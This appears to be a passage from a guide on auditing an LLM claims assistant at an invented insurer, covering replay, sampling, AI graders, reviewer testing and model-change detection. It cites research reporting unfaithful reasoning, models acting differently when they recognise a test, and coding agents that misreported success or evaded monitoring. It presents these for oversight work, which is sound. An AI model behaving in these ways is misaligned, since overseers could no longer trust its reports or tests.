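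The account used for the replay can also affect the result. Claude Fable 5.2 stores its reasoning in encrypted blocks that only the original customer account, or one linked to it, can use. If an auditor replays a longer conversation from an unlinked account, Anthropic's system drops the blocks and completes the request without an error, so she would be testing the model without some of the reasoning it had before.

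The auditor should fix the number of runs in advance, spread them over busy and quiet hours, and report all of them. Two or three runs are too few. Khatchadourian calculates that a system giving one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will return the same answer every time in 73% of three-run tests and 43% of eight-run tests. With 20 runs, the figure is about 12%.

If the stored output for a claim recommends refusal, the auditor could interpret 20 replays as follows. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which show how far the true rate might plausibly be from the sample rate.

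| Replays that recommend refusal | Likely refusal rate | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 84–100% | The configuration consistently leads to refusal, which supports the account in the records |
| 17 of 20 | 64–95% | Refusal is the usual result, but the claimant might have received the other recommendation by chance |
| 3 of 20 | 5–36% | The stored output is a less common result of the same system, and no reason to doubt the record |
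| 0 of 20 | 0–16% | Part of the configuration may be missing or wrong, so check that first |

If 17 of the 20 replays recommend refusal, the insurer shouldn't tell the claimant that the system "confirmed" its decision, because none of the 17 shows that the refusal was right. The three that recommend payment are a reason to have an experienced handler review the claim.

Even if none of the 20 reruns reproduces the recorded output, that doesn't show that somebody forged the record. The assistant handles enough requests that rare outputs will occur regularly, and they will be over-represented among complaints because complaints tend to come from people who received a bad result.

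### What recorded reasoning proves

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers have tested whether an investigator can treat that reasoning as the reason for the decision.

The best-known experiment on whether models disclose what influenced their answers is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so an auditor shouldn't take detail as a sign of honesty.

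A claim file can contain hints too. If a broker calls the claim "doubtful" in a covering letter, the model might recommend refusal because of that word, then write a sensible explanation about pipes that doesn't mention the letter.

Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used no planted hints. They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for contradictory answers backed by plausible arguments. They estimated the rate of such rationalisation at 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. METR repeated the hint experiment in 2025 with hints that took several steps to use, and found that the reasoning almost always showed the model using them.

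These results suggest that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, and less reliable when something simple sways the answer. Claims decisions probably include both kinds. The percentages don't apply to the claims assistant, because the experiments used different tasks, and models that vendors have since replaced.

Often the investigator won't have the model's full reasoning. Customers can see only a summary of it, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that reasoning is always on in that model, but the field for its text comes back empty unless the customer changes a setting. The reasoning blocks are also encrypted, so nobody can read them by inspecting a transcript, according to Anthropic's help page. An insurer that stores every block may therefore still have no readable reasons for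 a decision.

A readable summary is still worth keeping because it proves that the system returned that text at that time, and it can provide leads. If the summary for claim 2417 had said that the plumber gave no cause for the leak, an investigator who knew the report would have immediately suspected a missing page. If a summary mentions a detail that appears only on page 2, the model very probably received that page.

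The investigator can also check whether the stated grounds are true. For claim 2417, the grounds for refusal in the model's response were a gradual leak and clause 4.2. She can check whether clause 4.2 excluded gradual leaks in March and whether the plumber described one. These checks don't show why the model produced its response, but a refusal on false grounds is wrong regardless of the reason.

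### Testing what caused the decision

The audit trail doesn't show the cause either, because it establishes only the order of events, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. For claim 2417, it doesn't show whether the missing page led to the refusal.

Replay can test whether the missing page affects the recommendation, which the records can't show. If the vendor still offers the January model version, the auditor can run the claim 20 times as the software sent it and 20 times with page 2 restored, changing nothing else. Suppose 17 of the first 20 runs recommend refusal but only two of the second 20 do. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so she has good evidence that the missing page matters. She still can't be certain that it changed the output in March, because the model sometimes recommends refusal even with the full report.

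The comparison is harder for an agent that works through a long conversation. With Claude Fable 5.2, changing an earlier message invalidates the reasoning blocks after it, and by default Anthropic's system rejects a request that contains invalidated blocks. The auditor has to restart the agent from the point of the change and let it reason again, which adds variation and requires more runs.

The auditor can't rerun the reviewer's decision. The records show that the reviewer refused the claim 18 minutes after the model's recommendation, but not whether she would have paid it without one. Asking her in November won't settle this, because she doesn't remember the case and now knows about the complaint. The auditor can instead give several experienced handlers the full claim file without the recommendation. If they all decide to pay, the insurer should pay the claim, even though nobody can establish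 how much the recommendation influenced the reviewer.

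## Testing a system whose outputs vary

The board of the invented insurer wants to know how often the claims assistant and its reviewers get claims wrong. Replaying claim 2417 can help an investigator settle one complaint, but not answer that question. The auditor has to estimate an error rate from a sample and compare it with a tolerance, because the shortcut that lets auditors check ordinary software with very few tests doesn't work for a language model.

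### The test-once rule

The insurer's payment software holds any payment above €10,000 until a second employee releases it. If the software holds a payment of €10,001 and lets one of €9,999 through, it will apply the same rule to every other payment until somebody changes the program or its settings, so testing another 58 payments would add nothing.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the external auditors of US listed companies, calls this shortcut benchmarking. Its standard *AS 2201* lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if she verifies that the control has not changed since. The company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must also work, and she must keep testing them. The control depends on its data too, since a program that calculates interest will give wrong results if its table of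 rates is wrong. She must eventually retest the control, and how soon depends partly on how much damage an error would do. Internal auditors can use the same reasoning.

The late payments in August show why the conditions matter. The rule in the program was sound, but a supervisor could switch it off.

The test-once rule doesn't work for the claims assistant, even if nobody changes the system. Random draws and rounding can produce a different recommendation when the same claim is run again, so one right answer doesn't guarantee the next. The auditor also can't cover the assistant's logic with a few well-chosen cases. Two payments are enough to test a €10,000 limit, but people describe a burst pipe in too many ways for a couple of claims to cover.

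The PCAOB's standard describes benchmarking as especially effective for purchased software that the customer can't modify. A hosted model largely lacks this advantage because the vendor can modify it. Pinning the version would deal with that problem but not the other two.

Some parts of the system still need to be tested only once. If ordinary code sends every recommendation to a reviewer before a letter goes out, the auditor can test that code and then check that nobody has changed it. This leaves more time to examine the model and the reviewers.

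### Setting the tolerance

COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure "may need to evolve" for generative AI. It expects organisations to rely less on a single pass-or-fail result and more on tolerances across several measures, such as accuracy, data leakage, bias and security. That seems right for the claims assistant, which could refuse very few valid claims and still put one customer's diagnosis in another customer's letter.

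COSO doesn't specify how to combine the measures, and the choice can decide whether a system passes. If the insurer averages them, a system that leaks diagnoses can still pass because its accuracy is good. If failing any one of the six measures fails the whole system, a satisfactory system is more likely to fail by chance. When each test has a 5% chance of failing a satisfactory system and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The insurer could keep a separate tolerance for each measure and agree beforehand that a narrow failure leads to one larger test on new cases.

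As with the insurer's other criteria, the board should decide the tolerance before anyone sees results, though managers can propose it and the auditor can challenge it. COSO says metrics should align with the organisation's risk appetite, which is for the board to approve.

The board needs to see what a percentage means for customers. If the insurer refuses 5,000 claims a month, a tolerance of 2% allows up to 100 wrongful refusals. The board should also ask how often handlers wrongly refused claims before the insurer introduced the assistant. If the old rate was 1%, the insurer could double its error rate and still be within the tolerance.

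### What a sample can support

Suppose experienced handlers check 59 randomly chosen refusals and find none wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To state with the same confidence that it is below 1%, she needs 299 refusals without an error, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

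Each error she finds raises the number of cases she needs:

| Errors found | Cases needed for a rate below 5% | Below 2% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 386 | 773 |

The auditor has to choose the sample size in advance. If she plans for 149 cases, finds one error and then adds 87 more to reach 236, she has given the system a second chance to pass, and her confidence falls below 95%. The sample size she needs hardly depends on the number of refusals in the month, provided that number is much larger than the sample and the draw is random.

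Suppose handlers find three errors in 200 refusals. The observed error rate is 1.5%, which is below the 2% tolerance the insurer's board approved. To find the upper bound, the auditor looks for the true rate at which three or fewer errors in 200 would have only a 5% chance. That rate is about 3.8%. The sample supports a claim that fewer than 5% of refusals are wrong, but it doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below 2%. The auditor should either report the result as inconclusive or test a larger new sample.

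In the audit of large payments, four of 60 approvals were late, against a tolerance of 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, about 35% of such samples would contain four or more late approvals, so the count alone was poor evidence that the rate exceeded the tolerance. The finding was sound because the auditor also found the cause of the late approvals. The insurer's criterion for retrieving old configurations could pass a system that fails too often, because it accepts three failures in 60, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 12%.

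Random samples are also bad at finding rare errors, however severe. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses emergency accommodation to a family whose home has flooded in one claim in 1,000. That is 40 families a month, yet a random sample of 299 claims would miss all of them about 74% of the time. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, handlers would have to check nearly 30,000 claims and find no such errors.

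The auditor can test far fewer cases if she samples only from the claims where the errors can occur. If 400 claims a month involve an uninhabitable home, the 40 errors make up 10% of that group, and a random sample of 59 from it would miss them all only about 0.2% of the time. She should report this sample separately. Simply pooling it with the general sample would overstate the overall error rate, because these claims are 1% of the total but would be a much larger share of her cases.

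### Why repeated runs are not extra cases

An auditor who runs 50 claims four times each because outputs vary would overstate her evidence if she reported 200 tests. If the assistant misreads an unusual policy clause, it will probably misread it in most of the four runs, so each repeat run adds less evidence than a new claim would.

The correlation between runs of the same case shows how much information repeated runs add. At 0, the runs are as informative as separate cases, and at 1, every run repeats the first. The equivalent number of independent cases is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of runs per case and r is the correlation. If 50 claims are run four times each and the correlation is 0.6, the 200 runs are equivalent to 200 ÷ 2.8, or about 71 independent cases. More runs per claim would add little, since even thousands would raise that number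 to only about 83.

The analysis also has to account for the grouping. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used many related records from the same 162 clinical tasks. It calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, so that records from one task stayed together. An auditor who resampled individual runs would get an interval that was too narrow.

Repeated runs are worthwhile when establishing the right answer for a case takes much longer than comparing another output with it. Suppose a handler needs 30 minutes to work out what the insurer should have done with a claim, and one minute to check a recommendation against that. Fifty claims with four runs each take about 28 hours. Getting the same precision from single runs takes 71 claims and about 37 hours. If each new output needed a full review, the repeated runs would waste time.

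Repeated runs are also the only way to measure consistency. If 10 of the 50 claims get different recommendations across runs, some customers' outcomes depend on chance, even if the overall error rate is within tolerance. This inconsistency seems worth reporting to the board separately.

However, repeated runs test the system only as it is today. The insurer's records from March contain one output per claim, and nobody can now collect three more under the same conditions.

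### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the outputs are graded correctly. A tired handler makes mistakes, and so does another language model, which the insurer uses because it can grade thousands of recommendations overnight.

Suppose an AI grader flags 6% of the assistant's recommendations as wrong. Tests against human answers show that it catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 2% of good outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. In terms of error rates, it is:

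true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that gives (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1%. Out of 1,000 recommendations, about 51 are wrong, and the grader catches 41 of them. It also flags 19 of the 949 good ones, for a total of 60 flags. Nearly a third of the flags are false, and 10 real errors are not flagged.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the true error rate. This grader overstates the rate when fewer than about 9% of outputs are wrong and understates it when more are. An uncorrected figure could therefore understate the difference between a good system and a bad one.

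The corrected figure also needs a wider interval, because the grader's own error rates are estimates. Suppose the insurer measured them on 100 bad and 100 good outputs. With 1,000 graded recommendations, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval from 0% to about 8.6%, which is nearly useless. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, which is measured on the good outputs and applies to almost every recommendation. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find out which kind of output needs more human labels. With 1,000 good outputs instead of 100, the interval shrinks to about 3.0–7.6%.

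But that takes 1,100 human labels. If handlers instead checked 1,100 random recommendations without the AI grader and found the same 5.1%, the interval would be about 3.9–6.6%. When errors are rare, a grader like this one is more useful for finding suspicious cases than for measuring the error rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines how the correction can also go badly wrong when the grader is weak or when somebody reuses measurements from a different model. The correction divides by the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, which is 0.78 in the insurer's example. On biology questions, this difference was 0.38 for one grader on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any mistake in the inputs about elevenfold. An insurer that measured its grader on January's model should therefore measure it again when the model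 changes.

### How far to trust AI graders

Results from 2026 are mixed and depend heavily on what the grader can see. Ghafouri took correct records of AI agents working with patient data and planted a single error in each copy, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six AI graders then judged 416 faulty records and the correct originals. When they saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't tell faulty from correct. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved, they flagged only 6–8% of the correct records and could tell most of the faulty records from the correct ones.

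A grader for the claims assistant therefore needs the claimant's documents as well as the recommendation. In Ghafouri's tests, adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the graders overall and made them worse at noticing misreported values, so the insurer could reasonably leave the assistant's explanation out of what the grader sees. When errors are rare, even a 6% false-alarm rate makes most warnings false. If 1% of outputs are wrong and a grader catches every one, only about one warning in seven is real.

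A model grader can agree closely with people on well-defined questions. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted responses into three categories and agreed with human annotators 90–93% of the time. That is a good result for comparing models, but it is too imprecise for an auditor with a 2% tolerance, because the 7–10% disagreement is several times the error rate she is testing for.

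AI graders do less well on questions of judgment. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people on three sets of software-writing tasks. The best graders from the original studies agreed with the human panel less than a held-out human rater did, and three newer frontier models brought no consistent improvement. The people also disagreed with one another, and their scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale for nearly half of the messages describing a code change. The insurer should have two handlers grade some claims independently before it buys any grader. If they disagree about 8% of refusals, a measured error rate of 2% is meaningless until they have a rule for settling disputes.

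An AI grader's reliability can also depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the text. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, one AI grader met the standard for replacing an expert on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by AI. The claims assistant's outputs are all written by AI.

A panel of several AI graders may be no more valid than a single grader. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four of its graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and that adding graders didn't make the result more valid. It used only 50 items, but correlated errors are a plausible reason for the result. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. A grader that gives the same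 verdict every time may also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes two small graders whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

An auditor often doesn't need an AI grader to check rules about the order of events. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found that models get worse at checking such rules as the events get further apart and the number of rules grows. They had a model label the events and a formal checker test their order. Used this way, even small models matched or beat frontier models working alone. The insurer's software already records when a reviewer opens a document and when she refuses a claim, so a few lines of ordinary code can check that she opened the document before refusing the claim.

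### Testing the human reviewer

The reviewer is the insurer's main control over the assistant, and few complaints don't prove that she is effective. The model may have made few errors that month, or customers may not have known they could complain. Similarly, the PCAOB requires financial auditors to test a control directly. They can't infer that it works because they found no misstatements.

Managers usually first offer the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. On its own it's hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean an accurate model or inattentive reviewers. Together with the model's error rate, it limits the share of errors that reviewers could be catching. When the insurer ranked its systems, it assumed that 1% of recommendations, or 400 a month, were wrong. If reviewers override only 80 a month, they catch at most a fifth of those errors.

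Time per case can reveal approvals given without a review, such as one made after four seconds. A long time is weak evidence of a careful review, because the claim may have been waiting in a queue, as claim 2417 perhaps was for most of its 18 minutes. The auditor should measure from when the reviewer opens the file, and look at the fastest cases and those at the end of the working day, since an average would hide both.

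The most direct test is to plant errors. The auditor takes closed claims with a known correct outcome, attaches a wrong recommendation and puts them into the reviewers' normal queue. The software must block any letter or payment that would result. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, but not when. The insurer should settle the employment and data protection questions before testing begins.

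Some reviewers might catch every planted error by rejecting nearly everything. Ghafouri's paired design deals with this and should work for people too. The auditor gives one reviewer a claim with a wrong recommendation and another reviewer the same claim with the right one, then measures how much more often reviewers reject the wrong version.

Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors. That is 75%, the rate the insurer assumed in its ranking, but the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 85%. Reviewers would therefore miss roughly 60 to 150 of 400 wrong recommendations a month. The board can decide whether that is acceptable, but it should have set the limit before the test.

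COSO names over-reliance on AI outputs as a risk that controls should address. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested for this by giving 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%. Claims handlers do different work under different conditions, so the insurer can't assume these percentages apply to them. It also can't assume that hiring experienced reviewers solves the problem.

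### When the model recognises the test

Reviewers may notice a planted claim if the customer's name looks invented, and take more care with it. Models can also detect when they are being tested, and the effect on their behaviour is hard to predict.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1. An auditor who saw only the labelled runs of Fable 5.2 would have greatly underestimated how often it took the shortcut without the label.

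OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they compared did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Simply telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved the results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. So the auditor can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount, because she doesn't know whether recognition raised or lowered the results.

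The problem may grow, and it affects other kinds of oversight besides testing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

An internal auditor's best remedy is to sample real production records. When the assistant assessed claim 2417 in March, nobody had chosen it for an audit, so the later choice can't have influenced the output. A model might still treat a real claim as a test, but that is part of how it behaves in use, and the sample will include the effects. Production records also contain the bad scans, missing pages and odd spellings that people tend to leave out of test cases.

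AI developers and researchers have begun to work this way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of models in use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them and evading monitoring in about another 2%. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it failed to convert.

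For the claims assistant, the handlers who check the sampled refusals blind should see only the documents that the insurer had, or should have asked for, when it decided. Otherwise they may call a refusal wrong because of a report that arrived two months later.

Production records can't cover situations that haven't happened yet, such as the first major flood since the assistant went live, so the auditor still has to construct cases for them. She can make these cases harder to recognise as tests by adapting real claims, keeping their untidy formatting and sending them through the same software as everything else. The results show what the assistant might do in a flood, and she should keep them out of the error rate she reports for ordinary claims.

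## Auditing a system that keeps changing

A test result from March is weak evidence about the system running in November. The auditor needs to know what changed in between, whether anyone approved and tested the changes, and when the old result stops being useful.

### What can change, and who would know

| What changes | Example at the invented insurer | Who knows | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
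| Model | The vendor puts a new version behind a general model name | The vendor, and the insurer if the vendor tells it | A change notice, and the model name in each response |
| System prompt | A developer rewords the instruction about water damage | The developer and the approver | A new version in the change record |
| Retrieved data | An employee corrects a policy clause | The employee | An entry in the document store's log, and the old text if the store keeps it |
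| Tools | The search for earlier claims covers two years instead of five | The team that runs the search | That team's release notes, which the claims department may never see |
| Filters | The vendor blocks more descriptions of injuries | The vendor | Perhaps only a rise in empty responses |
| Users | Claimants write their claims with chatbots, and reviewers come to trust the assistant more | Nobody in particular | Longer claim texts and shorter review times |
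| The world | A court rules that a common exclusion is unfair | Lawyers and claims handlers | The judgment, but nothing in the system's logs |

Change control, the procedure for approving and testing changes, can't cover the changes in the last two rows because nobody at the insurer decides on them. In one COSO case study, an accounting team used AI to estimate monthly expenses from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI stopped recording the monthly cost, although nobody had changed the system. The team found the missing expense in its month-end checks.

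Simple counts can reveal some of these changes. In another COSO example, a freight carrier changed the format of its data, and fuel surcharges disappeared from a customer's cost reports. The customer then added a nightly check that every expected field had arrived. A nightly count of the pages sent to the claims assistant would have exposed configuration C-41 within a day, because the number of second pages fell to zero.

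Text that a provider adds to a customer's request can also change the reported number of input tokens. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the input token counts that providers reported with a separate count of the same messages. It scanned 75 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. At 44% of them, the reported count differed from what the model's official template would produce, in some cases because the provider had added a hidden system prompt.

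### Testing change control

The auditor first compares the live configuration with the approved one. She watches an engineer export the prompt, settings, filters and list of tools, then compares their hashes with those in the change record. A match shows only that the approved configuration was live that day, so for the rest of the year she lists every combination of prompt hash and model name in the output records and looks for any that nobody approved. She doesn't rely on the configuration identifier alone, because a developer could edit the prompt and leave the label C-46 in place.

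The vendor's usage data is a second source. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, for example, explains how customers can export their usage by model and API key (the credential a program uses to identify itself). A call to an unapproved model would appear in that export even if the insurer's own software had not logged it.

Next she traces each change to its approval and test. She can check every prompt change and sample the edits to policy documents, which are much more numerous. For each change she checks whether it was approved beforehand, whether someone other than the author approved it, and whether the test covered what had changed. C-41 would have passed the first two checks and failed the third, because none of its test claims had a second page. A useful further step comes from COSO's example of an AI that posts reconciled transactions, where staff sample the results in live use after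 anyone changes its confidence threshold.

To find unapproved changes, the auditor starts with evidence of changes, such as the document store's edit log, the deployment software's release list, and sudden jumps in the refusal rate. The auditor then looks for an approval for each change.

Urgent repairs need an exception to the approval rule. The insurer might let one developer fix a dangerous prompt at night if a second person reviews the change the next working day. The auditor should count these cases, because if a third of all changes are labelled emergencies, staff are probably using the exception to avoid approval.

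### Pinned versions and withdrawn models

A pinned version is a model version that the provider commits not to change. Pinning removes one source of change, but the provider can still change the hardware, the serving software and the filters around the model. The commitment ends when the provider retires the version.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model and emails customers who are using the model through Anthropic's own service. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail. Cloud platforms may have different dates, so customers there have to check. On 13 August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* announced that the Claude Sonnet 3.5 models would be retired on 22 October, 70 days later.

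An insurer that uses the model through another company's product depends on that company to tell it when the model will be retired. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation platform Make, warned customers that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date.

A redirected request may be harder to notice than a failed one. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. A customer who didn't read the changelog could have kept using the old name without realising that another model was answering.

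Once the vendor withdraws a model, the insurer can no longer replay old claims on it, test whether a missing page changed the recommendation, or run it on new cases. The stored inputs, outputs and decisions remain usable, and a legal hold can preserve them, but it can't keep the vendor's model running. If claim 2417 is still in dispute when the retirement notice arrives, the auditor should run any replays she needs before the model is withdrawn. The insurer should also run the old model several times on its test cases and keep the results for comparison with the replacement.

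Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for comparative work. It has committed to preserving the models' weights long term and hopes to make past models available again, but neither gives an insurer access to a retired model in time to handle a complaint.

### Has the system become worse, or just different?

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early study of changing models. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks, including mathematics, code and medical exam questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved greatly on the same task.

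Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues' own explanation was that the June version was less inclined to follow prompts asking it to reason step by step. This partly supports the objection, because that version might have done better with a different prompt. The study also compared two versions that were openly labelled as different, so it wasn't evidence that OpenAI had secretly altered a fixed version.

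The criticism matters less to a customer whose prompt has stopped working. If a new model puts its recommendation after the explanation instead of before it, the insurer's software may misread every response, however capable the model is. The auditor should therefore try repairing the prompt or the software before reporting that the model has deteriorated.

### A fixed test set and a control chart

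To detect unannounced changes, the insurer can run the same closed claims through the assistant on a schedule and plot the results on a control chart, whose limits show how far the results normally vary.

Suppose the invented insurer runs 200 claims through the assistant every Monday. In the first 20 runs, the assistant got an average of eight wrong, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, which is 12.5 here, so 13 or more errors would prompt an investigation.

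The auditor should check that the limit was calculated from repeated runs of these claims. A formula that treats them as a new random sample each week would give a standard deviation of 2.8 and a limit of 16.3. If the assistant's errors then doubled to about 16 a week, most weeks would still fall below the limit and trigger no warning.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at catching small, lasting changes. Each week the insurer takes its error count, subtracts the usual eight and an allowance of one, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. Five weeks with 10, 10, 11, 10 and 11 errors bring the total to 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. With an alarm at 6, the chart signals in the fifth week, although no single week reached 13 errors.

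Because the fixed claims never change, they can't reveal changes in users or the world, so the insurer still needs fresh samples from production. Their correct answers can also become outdated, as some did when the insurer added a frost exclusion in June. Developers may tune the prompt until it does well on these claims, so the auditor should keep some of them secret.

### How many cases a comparison needs

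The weekly chart shows whether the assistant behaves differently on 200 particular claims. The auditor needs a larger comparison to find out whether a new version is less accurate on claims in general.

Suppose she wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 96% to 92%, which would mean 1,600 more wrong recommendations a month. She accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size (80% power). If each version gets its own random sample, the number of cases per version is approximately:

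(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.96 × 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.08) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 550

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance, and 0.04 is the fall she wants to detect. The two samples total 1,100 claims. Detecting a fall of one percentage point, from 96% to 95%, would take about 6,700 claims per version.

She needs far fewer claims if she tests both versions on the same ones, because only the claims that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If the new version fails on 5% of claims that the old one got right, and corrects 1% that the old one got wrong, about 290 claims are enough. If the two versions' errors are independent, she needs about 550 claims, which is half the total for separate samples.

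Establishing the right answers for 290 claims at 30 minutes each takes handlers 145 hours, or about four weeks' work for one person. They can do this within 60 days' notice, but it leaves less time to fix any problems the comparison reveals. An insurer that prepares the cases beforehand can use most of the notice period for fixes.

### Checking from outside whether a model has changed

Researchers have developed much cheaper tests that detect a change without measuring accuracy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities each service reported for the first token of its response. Because these probabilities fluctuate, the researchers looked for large, unusual shifts in the averages. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, but none at OpenAI's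 19 endpoints.

They couldn't confirm most of these suspicions. Of the four providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned the probabilities it needs.

The test in the 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so that a slight change to the model can change which one it picks. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched Together AI's announced redirection. At those endpoints' prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The test works best at temperature 0, which some current models don't let customers set, and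 it failed at two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning.

An auditor can borrow the idea by adding some borderline claims to the weekly test, since the assistant's results on these are the most likely to change when the model does. She should report those results separately, because combining them with the rest would make the assistant look less accurate than it is on ordinary claims.

### Checking that the vendor serves the model it names

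A change test compares a service with its own past, so it can't show that the service ever ran the right model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Different answers don't prove that a reseller swapped the model, however, and an endpoint that passes the check may change later.

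A provider could also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each returned text would be if that model had written it. Honest providers may use different settings, which shift the results for the whole batch, so the test adjusts for that shift before counting the responses that still look unusual.

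When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at any of 26 endpoints that the researchers treated as honest. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such case, it detected at most 7% of substitutions, even when the old release answered a quarter of the requests. This gap is serious because an older release is one of the more plausible substitutes for a vendor to leave running under a new name.

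AgentProv tells models apart by the tools they choose. Wang and colleagues offered models several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and compared which ones the models chose. With 1,000 requests per endpoint, at a cost of under a dollar, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. When the researchers added various system prompts to five small models, AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in one of 15 tests. An established method that compares the models' text made this mistake in 10, and the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) made it in eight.

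But AgentProv missed a provider that sent half its GPT-4o requests to the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. It also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model, that copy is the vendor's official service, so an insurer can use AgentProv to test a reseller but not the vendor. API-TAIL needs the model's weights, which the insurer doesn't have. An insurer that buys a closed model directly from the vendor can look for changes but must largely trust the vendor about which model it is getting.

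After any alarm, auditors should test again before accusing the vendor, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an honest vendor two or three times a year.

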